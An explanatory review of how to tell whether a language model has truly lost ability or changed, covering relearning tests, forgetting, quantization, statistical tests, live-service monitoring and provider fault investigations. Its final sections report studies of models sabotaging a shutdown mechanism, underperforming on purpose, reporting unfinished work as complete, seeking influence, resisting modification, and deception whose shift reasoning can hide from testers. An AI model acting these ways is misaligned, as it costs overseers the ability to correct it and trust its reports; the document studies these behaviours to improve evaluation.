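A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so it is better to count a question as solved only if the right answer is the model's most common answer. Results can vary a lot between runs even with little randomness. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions at a low randomness setting, the model got more than half of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

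With an open-weight model, the tester can skip the written reply and compare the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares this method with ordinary prompting on the same test items. Scoring by probability avoids refusals, formatting errors and cut-off replies, so a recovered score suggests that the model still has the knowledge but no longer shows it in its replies. The method can overstate a model's ability, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and common words tend to get higher probabilities whether or not they are correct.

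### Brief fine-tuning and its control

The strongest step is to train the model a little and test it again. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* objects that this creates a new model instead of examining the old one. If the ability returns, that is therefore evidence about what the old weights stored, but it doesn't show that users could have used the ability before the extra training.

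When a model regains an ability after further training, the training may have taught the skill again. One safeguard is to train on material that doesn't contain the lost content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a model recovered removed answers after training on questions in the same format about different people or things. Training on the same people or things in a different format didn't have this effect. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models that seemed to have lost mathematical ability regained it after training on format alone.

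Even this safeguard can fail. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. The model was released before those authors were invented, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. After training on 100 to 500 of the questions, it still did significantly better on questions it hadn't seen, probably because it had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

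A stronger control is to compare how quickly the model relearns the skill with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs on both languages were nearly identical. But when the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in models that had kept only addition and subtraction.

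Psychologists who study memory call this head start "savings". One way to express it is:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps to learn for the first time)

If an updated model needs 100 training steps to reach 80% accuracy and a model that never had the skill needs 400, the savings are 75%. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this kind of test to speech models trained on one language and then switched to another. The researchers counted the steps each model needed to reach a set accuracy in the first language, and compared this with the number needed by models trained only on the second.

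Slow relearning is weaker evidence that an ability is gone than fast relearning is that some of it remains. *UNO* (2025) describes image generators trained to stop producing a certain class of image. With pictures of faces, all of them recovered the class more readily than a control that had never seen it, but with handwritten digits, all of them recovered it less readily. Training to forget can apparently make a model resist relearning, so relearning no faster than a control doesn't prove that the ability is completely gone.

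Someone testing an update to a commercial model rarely has a version that never learned the skill. If the provider allows fine-tuning, a rough substitute is to measure how fast the updated model learns invented material of the same kind and difficulty.

### Spurious forgetting

Training a model on something new often lowers its scores on what it learned before. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed that much of this forgetting can be only apparent. They invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and a university, and trained a model from scratch on half of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally trained it on 20,000 new people.

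Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of 62,500 steps of this last stage. To test whether the model had lost the knowledge, the researchers retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% if the retraining began within those first 150 steps, and 96% if it began at the end of the stage. Retraining on one invented person's birthday can't teach the model another person's, so the model must have kept nearly all of the facts. The four-point shortfall at the end of the stage may be a real loss.

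Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of task. The term doesn't refer to safety, but refusals followed a similar pattern. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed how it described itself lowered its rate of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This result is weaker evidence than the one with invented people, because the test included no harmless requests and so couldn't detect over-refusal.

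Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that lost facts can return without any retraining on old material. They also used invented people and trained their model only on new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. They split the change in the model's scores for possible answers into two parts:

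change for an old fact = shift shared by all old facts + drift specific to that fact

Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The collapse was therefore a temporary loss of access, while the slow decline was lasting damage to individual facts. In a simpler network with the same pattern, most of the hidden facts still ranked first among the answers of their own group when the collapse was at its worst. Scoring by probability can reveal this kind of surviving knowledge.

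The researchers then tried this on OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, using real facts that it knew. After training on invented people, the model recovered many of the old facts. After training on real products and their makers, it didn't, even once it had learned every new fact. Most of the old facts came back when the researchers removed a single component from the change to each weight matrix, while removing a random component of the same size had no such effect. The experiment covered only one pretrained model, but it shows that a drop can persist through further training and still be mostly reversible.

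Some forgetting is probably real. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that a small model trained on a very large amount of data may have to overwrite old information to make room for new information.

### Compression as a known loss

Compression is a clearer case of true loss. Quantization, a form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 3-bit number only eight, so the rounding loses information. Researchers can measure the damage because they still have the original model.

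Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of two reasoning models to 3 bits by the simplest method in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* The average score on three mathematics tests fell from 82.9% to 0.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 63.6% to 10.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, raised the smaller model's score only to 10.8%, because the model produced too few valid attempts to reward. Long training to imitate the original model raised it to 55.5%. This doesn't show that the ability survived the rounding, because the original model could have taught it again.

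A true loss should persist when the tester changes the prompt, the format and the effort setting. Studies of compressed models show parts of this pattern. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) used a better 3-bit method on Qwen3-4B, but the model's score on the 2025 AIME contest still fell from 23 of 30 problems to 6. Too little reasoning can't explain the drop, because the compressed model wrote 45% more reasoning. Too much reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause either. With another 3-bit method, three prompts that discouraged long reasoning lowered accuracy on programming problems from 88% to between 77% and 83%.

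Prejzner tested the effect of format by letting the software repair malformed steps. The 11-billion-parameter model completed 48 of 67 tasks at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits, and repair raised the 2-bit count only to 5. At 8 bits, the same kind of repair raised the 7-billion-parameter model's count from 30 to 38, so formatting accounted for a good part of that model's failures.

The damage from compression depends on the model and the task. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 4 bits lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.1% to 72.7%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model's from 21.3% to 12.8%. The compressed Qwen3-4B that failed most of the AIME problems lost only about 3 points on general tests, so someone who checked only those tests might have concluded that the compression did almost no harm.

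### Counting the questions that flipped

A claim of lost ability also has to rule out chance. If both versions answer the same questions, McNemar's test can do this, as it did for GPT-4's coding scores. Suppose that an old version gets 80 of 100 questions right and a new one gets 72:

| Invented example | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 68 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 16 |

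Of the 16 questions that flipped, the new version lost 12 and gained 4. If the update was equally likely to help or hurt on each of these, the split is like the result of 16 coin tosses. The chance of at least 12 heads is 2,517 in 65,536, or 3.8%, which is below the conventional 5% threshold.

For L losses and G gains, with n = L + G, the calculation is:

p = [C(n, L) + C(n, L + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2^n

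C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This calculation is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for detecting losses. If the new version had lost 20 questions and gained 12, the score would have dropped by the same 8 points, but p would have been 11%. Treating the two scores as results from separate sets of questions gives a p of about 9%, so that analysis would not have detected the loss in the table.

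The one-sided test is valid only if the tester set out to look for a loss. Testing for a change in either direction doubles the probability from 3.8% to 7.7%, which is above the threshold. Larger losses can fall well below the threshold even in a two-sided test. Between 3 and 2 bits, a third model in Prejzner's study lost 14 tasks and gained none, a result with a two-sided probability of about 1 in 8,000 by chance.

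The number of flips alone isn't evidence of a loss. Kübler and colleagues ran two compressed variants of Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. One flipped 8.7% of the original model's results and the other flipped 9.0%. In the first variant, gains and losses almost canceled out. In the second, losses outnumbered gains by about 200, which lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. Chance would produce a drop that large about twice in 100,000 times. With so many questions, the test can detect losses as small as 0.3 points, which most users would never notice.

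Repeated runs of an unchanged model again supply the baseline. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original model with the same command, 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the software or hardware flipped up to 2.8%, although overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points.

Sometimes a whole run goes wrong. Prejzner ran the 8-bit version of the 11-billion-parameter model three times with random sampling, and it completed 8, 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks. Many of the failures in the first run involved malformed steps that led to further errors. McNemar's test assumes that the flips are independent, so using it to compare the first two runs would indicate a very large loss even though the model was the same.

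The tester should compare several runs of the old version with one another before comparing them with the new version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of check a null test and uses it for dispositions. If the new version's scores fall within the range of the old version's repeat runs, the tester has no good evidence of a loss.

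## Live services and provider investigations

Customers of a live service often can't run an old version next to the new one, because the provider has withdrawn it. They can only keep sending the service the same requests and watch for a change in the replies. These tests are better at detecting a change than at identifying its cause, which could be in any layer of the service.

### Detecting a change from outside

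The most sensitive tests look at the model's probabilities instead of its answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent each service the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them over several requests and compared two periods:

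S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They then shuffled the requests between the two periods many times to see how often chance alone gave an S that large. In trials on small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The published weights of those models don't change, but a host can switch to a compressed copy, edit the system prompt, update its software or move to different hardware. The test doesn't distinguish between these causes, and the providers wouldn't give details.

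Many services don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by finding prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change in the service alters how often each one appears. It applies this method to 131 services.

Neither test shows whether a service got worse, since "x" has no right answer. Testing for a decline requires tasks with correct answers, and the scores on those are noisier. For *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on leading models each day in late August 2026. The scores varied so much that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 kept changing places in the top three. In a nine-day trial in July, Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported changes to the model. The timing of those changes is consistent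 with a decline, but nine days of noisy scores are weak evidence of one.

Small tests can still catch real faults. In January 2026, after an outside tracker reported that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was performing worse, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed on the forum Hacker News that the tool's harness had been faulty from January 26 to 28. A co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench replied that the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Chance alone can move a day's score by as much as 14 points in either direction with 50 tasks, compared with about 2.5 points with 300 tasks run five times.

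Repeated tests often find no lasting change. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) reports no strong evidence of drift in one dated GPT-5.4 snapshot tested on the same 164 programming tasks in spring and again in August. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that a model's scores varied by day of the week but showed no overall trend. An afternoon of poor responses is therefore weak evidence that the provider changed anything.

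### Three unexplained shifts in a month

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested five chatbot setups through their ordinary chat interfaces, twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. He asked each one to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imagined reforms, and to comment on each in up to 100 characters.

He also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Claude Sonnet 5 answered January 2026 on 23 days and August 2026 on six. On one more day it gave both answers, so he left that day out. Its other replies differed between the two groups of days:

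| Claude Sonnet 5 | Days it stated August | Days it stated January |
|---|---|---|
| Average comment length | 82.5 characters | 71.0 characters |
| Average score for the reforms (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.67 |
| How contested it rated the reforms (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.78 |
| Presidential actions scored as zero | 4.6% | 2.1% |

Comment length alone wouldn't have been convincing, because it was also high on three other days. The best evidence comes from September 22, in the middle of the unusual period, when Sonnet went back to stating January for one day. Its comment length also returned to normal that day, as did its ratings of how contested the reforms were, and both shifted again the next day.

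Vasilyev concludes that a different model or configuration was probably running under the same name. It wasn't the newly released Sonnet 5.5, whose stated cutoff was June 2026. Either new weights or a new system prompt could explain the data, since a new prompt could alter both the stated cutoff and the style of the replies. The data also don't show a decline, because the questions had no correct answers.

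The other two shifts looked very different. When Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product, the average comment on a presidential action grew from 30.8 to 89.5 characters, and the model became less confident and scored the actions more mildly. Mistral mentions the move in its release notes but doesn't name the new version's model there.

Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At high effort, the share of actions it scored as zero rose from 0.3% to 8.0%. The length of its comments and its stated cutoff didn't change, so a test that tracked only those would have missed the shift. Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

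### Length as a sign of change

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, argue that rising standards among human judges can explain complaints about unchanged models. To check whether 40 supposedly fixed models on Chatbot Arena had changed, they measured trends in answer length between May 2023 and August 2024. They adjusted for the opposing model, the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English.

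Only eight of the 40 models had stable answer length under a strict standard, which required a trend below 0.5% a month, or below 1% and not statistically significant. But 24 of the other 32 had trends more than twice their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

Some of these were open-weight models. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew 5.9% longer each month for almost four months, or about 25% in total, even though its published weights did not change. The host may have changed the system prompt, the output limit or the software. Visitors may also have started asking questions that needed longer answers, and the adjustments would only partly correct for that.

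Answers from two dated snapshots, GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), became 3–4% shorter each month. Llama's answer length changed even faster, so a trend of that size doesn't prove that the companies secretly replaced the models' weights. The Opus 5 episode shows that something can also change while answer length stays stable. A change in length is still a good reason to run the recovery tests, starting with the prompt and the effort setting.

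### Anthropic's 2026 investigation of Claude Code

A provider can investigate further than outside testers can, because it has a record of its changes and can undo them one at a time. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. At first, it did not reproduce the problem in its staff's use of the tool or in its evaluations. It eventually found three causes, none of them in the model's weights.

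The first was a lower default for reasoning effort. At high effort, Opus 4.6's reasoning sometimes ran so long that the program seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic changed the default from high to medium. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

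The second cause was a bug in the harness. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic added a feature to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program deleted it again on every later turn. As the model lost more of this record, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug. It released a fix on April 10.

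The third was an instruction about length. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so on April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

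This method, called ablation, is the provider's version of a recovery test. The result is good evidence that the instruction did some harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error, and the 3% comes from only one of the evaluations it ran. Anthropic also says that the instruction hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes, so the same instruction might do less harm in another product.

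Users could have undone the first change by raising the effort level and avoided the second by starting a new session. According to Anthropic, developers who used the models directly through its API (the interface for other companies' software) were unaffected.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 saved sessions. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit this account of lower effort and lost reasoning.

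Outsiders can misread changes in visible reasoning. In reply to one detailed analysis of the complaints, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, explained that a February update had hidden the model's thinking from the screen without reducing it. Someone who measured only the text on the screen would have wrongly concluded that the model was reasoning much less.

InfoQ also mentions two complaints that Anthropic's account doesn't settle. One user reported that brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after the company said it had removed the limits, and that countering them improved the output. Others found that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and that users could see this only in detailed logs. That would be a different kind of change, because a weaker model would be doing part of the work.

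### Faults in how a provider runs the model

The 2026 faults affected the model's input and how long it reasoned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the system that runs the model and selects its output words.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the replies got worse. Anthropic calls this an infrastructure bug but doesn't explain why those servers gave worse replies or say whether they ran the same weights as the usual servers.

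The second fault was in the software for TPUs, a type of chip made by Google. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Replies to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug was in the step that picks each token from among the most likely ones. On TPUs, parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could produce different results for which token was most likely, so the most likely token was sometimes excluded. Anthropic had worked around this since December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying problem and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

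These last two faults could make a model look as if it had lost ability, because it would still attempt every task in the usual format but get more answers wrong. Rewording the request or raising the effort wouldn't reliably help, because both faults occurred after the model had calculated its probabilities. Comparing platforms would have been more useful, since neither fault affected the same models on Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

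Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an occasional wrong token may not change the final answer. The company responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the live service. It also said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

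OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding tool, in October 2025. The team moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 internal feature switches, and tested its hardware and recent software versions. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small problems but no single large one.

One fault in token selection, much like Anthropic's second fault of 2025, made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also did slightly worse in evaluations, so OpenAI stopped using it.

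When a conversation nearly fills the space available, Codex has the model summarize it and then continues from the summary. The team's evaluations showed that performance fell with each summary in a session. A growing share of sessions used summaries, so customers could get worse results on average even if OpenAI had changed nothing that month.

OpenAI also evaluated two months of changes to Codex's prompts and concluded that they hadn't caused a decline. That may be right, but evaluations can miss one. Anthropic's word limits passed several weeks of tests before a broader set revealed the 3% drop.

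The main faults from the three investigations can be sorted by what they changed:

| Fault | What it changed | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's lower default effort | A setting | Raise the effort |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Conversation history | Start a new session |
| Claude Code's word limits | System prompt | Use the API without that prompt |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Server configuration | Compare platforms |
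| Claude's two token faults | Token selection | Compare platforms |
| Codex's repeated summaries | Conversation history | Start a new session |
| Codex's language switching | Token selection | Search replies for stray languages |
| Codex's older hardware | Hardware | Test each type separately |

A customer could try most of these checks, but only the provider can usually choose which hardware handles a request.

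### The "lazy" GPT-4

In late 2023, many people complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. For example, it would leave out part of a program and write a comment telling the user to fill in the rest. According to CIO Dive, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought the system could still do such tasks but was telling users to do the work themselves.

On December 8, ChatGPTapp, OpenAI's ChatGPT account on X, acknowledged the complaints. It said the company hadn't updated the model since November 11 and hadn't intended the change. In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI added that the model hadn't "somehow changed itself" and that the differences might affect only some prompts. OpenAI also explained that separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce models that differ in writing style, refusals and test scores.

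These statements rule out an update after November 11, but the November version could still have been lazier than the one before. If so, the weights had changed and the complaints took a few weeks to build up.

Another theory was that the model wrote less because it was given the date and had learned from its training data that people slow down in December. Rob Lynch, a product manager, found that GPT-4 Turbo gave longer replies when the prompt gave the month as May instead of December. Some people had trouble reproducing this result, and Matei Zaharia, who worked on the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 snapshots, thought the difference was small enough to be chance.

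The most useful measurements came from Aider, an open-source coding assistant. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks in which a model had to move a piece of code out of a large Python class and make it a separate function. An automatic check compared the amount of code in the new function with the amount in the original, so a model that replaced the code with a comment would fail the task.

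GPT-4 Turbo's November version passed 20% of the tasks when it had to write its edits as find-and-replace blocks. With unified diffs, a standard notation that marks added and removed lines, it passed 61%, and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4.

Aider credits the new format with making the model less lazy, but that explains only part of the gain. The model passed about 36 more tasks, while only 12 tasks had contained lazy comments before the change. Many of the other failures were probably edits that didn't apply correctly or produced broken code. The test therefore measures both omitted work and trouble with the format.

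The June 2023 version of GPT-4 also improved with unified diffs, from 26% to 59%. The format affected scores much more than the model version did. The June version may still have been the better of the two, because 28% of the files were too long for it to read, which held down its score.

In January 2024, OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo preview meant to complete tasks more thoroughly and reduce laziness (OpenAI, *New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). But in Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the new model did better than the November one with the old edit format and worse with unified diffs, so a tester could have judged the fix a success or a failure depending on the format.

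That April, Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reported results for the next version on two kinds of task. On 133 short exercises it scored 62%, against 63–66% for earlier GPT-4 models, a gap of a few exercises. On 89 long tasks it scored 34%, and Aider judged it the laziest coder of all the GPT-4 Turbo models. This pattern fits a model that has kept its basic coding skill but leaves out more work when a file is long. It could also reflect a weakness with long files. A rerun that explicitly demanded the complete code would have helped to separate the two explanations.

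### Two meanings of "the model got worse"

After reading Anthropic's 2026 account, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the complaints came from real problems but that the models "were not to blame". By this standard, a model gets worse only if its weights change for the worse. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability fits this standard. The standard is useful in practice because, if the weights are the same, the provider can restore the old performance by undoing the other changes.

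Customers, however, use the whole service. High effort was always available in Claude Code, but most people kept the medium default, so in their experience the product got worse. Anthropic called that default "the wrong tradeoff". InfoQ quoted a commenter who objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one.

In the 2026 faults, the product got worse but the model didn't. The GPT-4 episode is harder to classify. OpenAI released new versions with new weights, so the model did change, but Aider's short exercises suggest that it lost little programming skill. The main change may have been in how much work it did without being pushed.

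The claim that the weights stayed the same also depends on the company's word. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to investigate thoroughly, but also an interest in reassuring customers. Their admissions of specific faults are fairly credible, because such admissions are embarrassing and some match what users had reported. Their reassurances are harder to assess. Anthropic published no data to show that its API was unaffected in 2026, and one commenter suspected that it had deleted old reasoning to save money rather than time. Customers can check part of what a company says by running the same tasks every day through both the coding tool and the API. A fault in the tool's harness should lower only the tool's score, while a change to the weights should affect both scores.

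## Which changes bear on a model's dispositions

A change to a model's weights can affect how it formats code, how well it does mathematics, or whether it accepts correction. The last matters most for alignment. A disposition carries over to situations nobody has tested and, unlike the effect of a system prompt, remains when someone deletes the prompt.

A change in behavior is evidence about a model's dispositions to the extent that it:

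- arises in the model and not in a prompt, setting or filter around it;
- survives rewording and reformatting;
- remains when the tester holds ability fixed;
- concerns a choice between aims, such as pleasing the user and telling the truth.

The first three conditions rule out simpler explanations, and the last identifies the changes relevant to alignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend similar checks for research on deception and other humanlike failures. They advise researchers to vary the wording, measure general ability, and test whether the model misunderstood its instructions. In one experiment they discuss, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

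Comparing two versions of a model usually shows only what each one does. Gupta and colleagues consider such a comparison enough to justify closer monitoring. To support a claim about why a model behaves as it does, researchers need to change the suspected cause and check whether the behavior changes too.

### Five kinds of change

The code fences that GPT-4 began adding in June 2023 probably came from the model itself, since both snapshots received the same prompts. But the fences affected only the layout of the reply, and the apparent decline in its code disappeared when the researchers removed them, so they are almost no evidence of what GPT-4 would do when aims conflict.

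Shorter replies may come from an instruction, such as the word limits in Claude Code's system prompt, and then they aren't evidence about the model. If they come from the weights, the change is usually one of style. The change would matter more if the model mainly dropped content that users need but may not want to hear, such as warnings and admissions of doubt.

Reporting skipped work as done is the most worrying of the five. When GPT-4 Turbo left a comment telling the user to fill in the rest of a program, the user could see what was missing. A model that leaves out the same code but reports that the program is complete may be putting the appearance of success ahead of honesty.

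The false report could also be a mistake. A model that has lost part of its conversation history, as happened in Claude Code in 2026, may have no record of what it left undone. A tester can show the model its own output and ask what is missing. If the model reliably finds the gap but keeps reporting unfinished work as complete across different tasks and wordings, inability is not a good explanation for the false reports.

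More refusals may come from a filter, which on Claude Opus 5 blocked about as many test prompts as the model itself declined. The model's own refusals involve a choice between aims, because it gives up some helpfulness to avoid possible harm. An increase in these refusals is therefore evidence about a disposition, but not necessarily of worse alignment, since a model that declines more harmful requests and no more harmless ones has improved.

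A lost skill is a change in ability, so it normally isn't evidence about a model's dispositions. The exception is when a model underperforms on purpose. One sign of this would be that the model scores lower on equally hard questions when a high score has consequences it tends to avoid.

### Are effort and obedience dispositions too?

One objection is that effort and instruction-following are themselves dispositions. If a disposition is a stable tendency in how a model chooses to act, a model that reliably does as little work as possible seems to have one. So does a model that reliably ignores a request for plain code.

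Even a tendency to use bullet points is a disposition under a broad definition, but whether a tendency matters for alignment depends on what the model gives up by following it. A model that works less because the provider lowered its effort setting is doing what the provider asked. The case is different if the model cuts corners even though the user clearly asked for thorough work and the model has the ability and token budget to do it. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot came close to this when it left out the working the prompt requested, although a more insistent prompt might have restored it.

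A decline in instruction-following is harder to dismiss, because accepting correction also requires following instructions. A model that adds commentary when told to return only code might also edit a file it was told to leave alone. That is a good reason to test whether it respects limits, but the formatting lapse alone is weak evidence that it won't.

Tendencies that sound related can change separately. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misbehavior. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

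shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For Gemma-3-4B, the average shift was 0.583 for deception and 0.005 for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, so a shift of 0.583 is a rise of roughly 17 to 31 percentage points. Even so, a test of sycophancy alone would have missed the change in deception.

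### How reasoning can hide a disposition

In October 2026, Kaplan published an experiment that deliberately changed models' dispositions. He fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 6,000 medical questions, with the same amount of training, but varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He repeated this at a few percentages with Llama 3.1 8B, which, unlike Qwen, has no separate reasoning phase.

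Kaplan then tested the copies on three dispositions. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model sought resources, access or influence beyond what its task needed. Thirty more tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions came in six wordings. The third test used 35 clearly harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model sorted the replies.

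In the main comparisons, the baseline was the copy trained only on correct medical answers. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior even when the data is harmless, and this baseline separates that effect from the effect of the harmful answers.

Every copy answered every question twice, to check that the test finds no difference when nothing has changed. On self-interest, two samples from the same copy typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' replies rather than from the judge's sorting of them, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

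Kaplan also calculated the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% test. A true shift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total, to have an 80% chance of passing, so 2.8 standard errors is the smallest detectable shift. For self-interest, this was about 3 points with Qwen's reasoning on and between 6.5 and 8 with it off. For harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points, because that set was small and had no alternative wordings. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

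The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct answers:

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

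The copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful data moved only 1.2 points with reasoning on, too little to distinguish from zero, but 30.4 points with reasoning off. On medical questions it hadn't seen in training, it gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. A tester who left reasoning on would have concluded that the harmful training had almost no effect.

A small amount of reasoning hid most of the shift. In another run with the 75% copy, the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 points with 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the model usually ran out of tokens before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the shift, but the evidence for this was weaker.

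The model doesn't appear to be hiding bad intentions behind good answers. For the 75% copy, Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer in only six of 349 cases. He suggests that, because the training examples contained no reasoning, the training mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer.

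Kaplan argues that the results with reasoning off show what the model learned. To support this, he measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. The copy trained on 75% harmful data had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful copy, and its self-interest with reasoning off had moved by about the same proportion. But he also measured the internal activity with reasoning off, so the two results are less independent than they look. Training on correct advice also moved this measure, about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model more self-interested.

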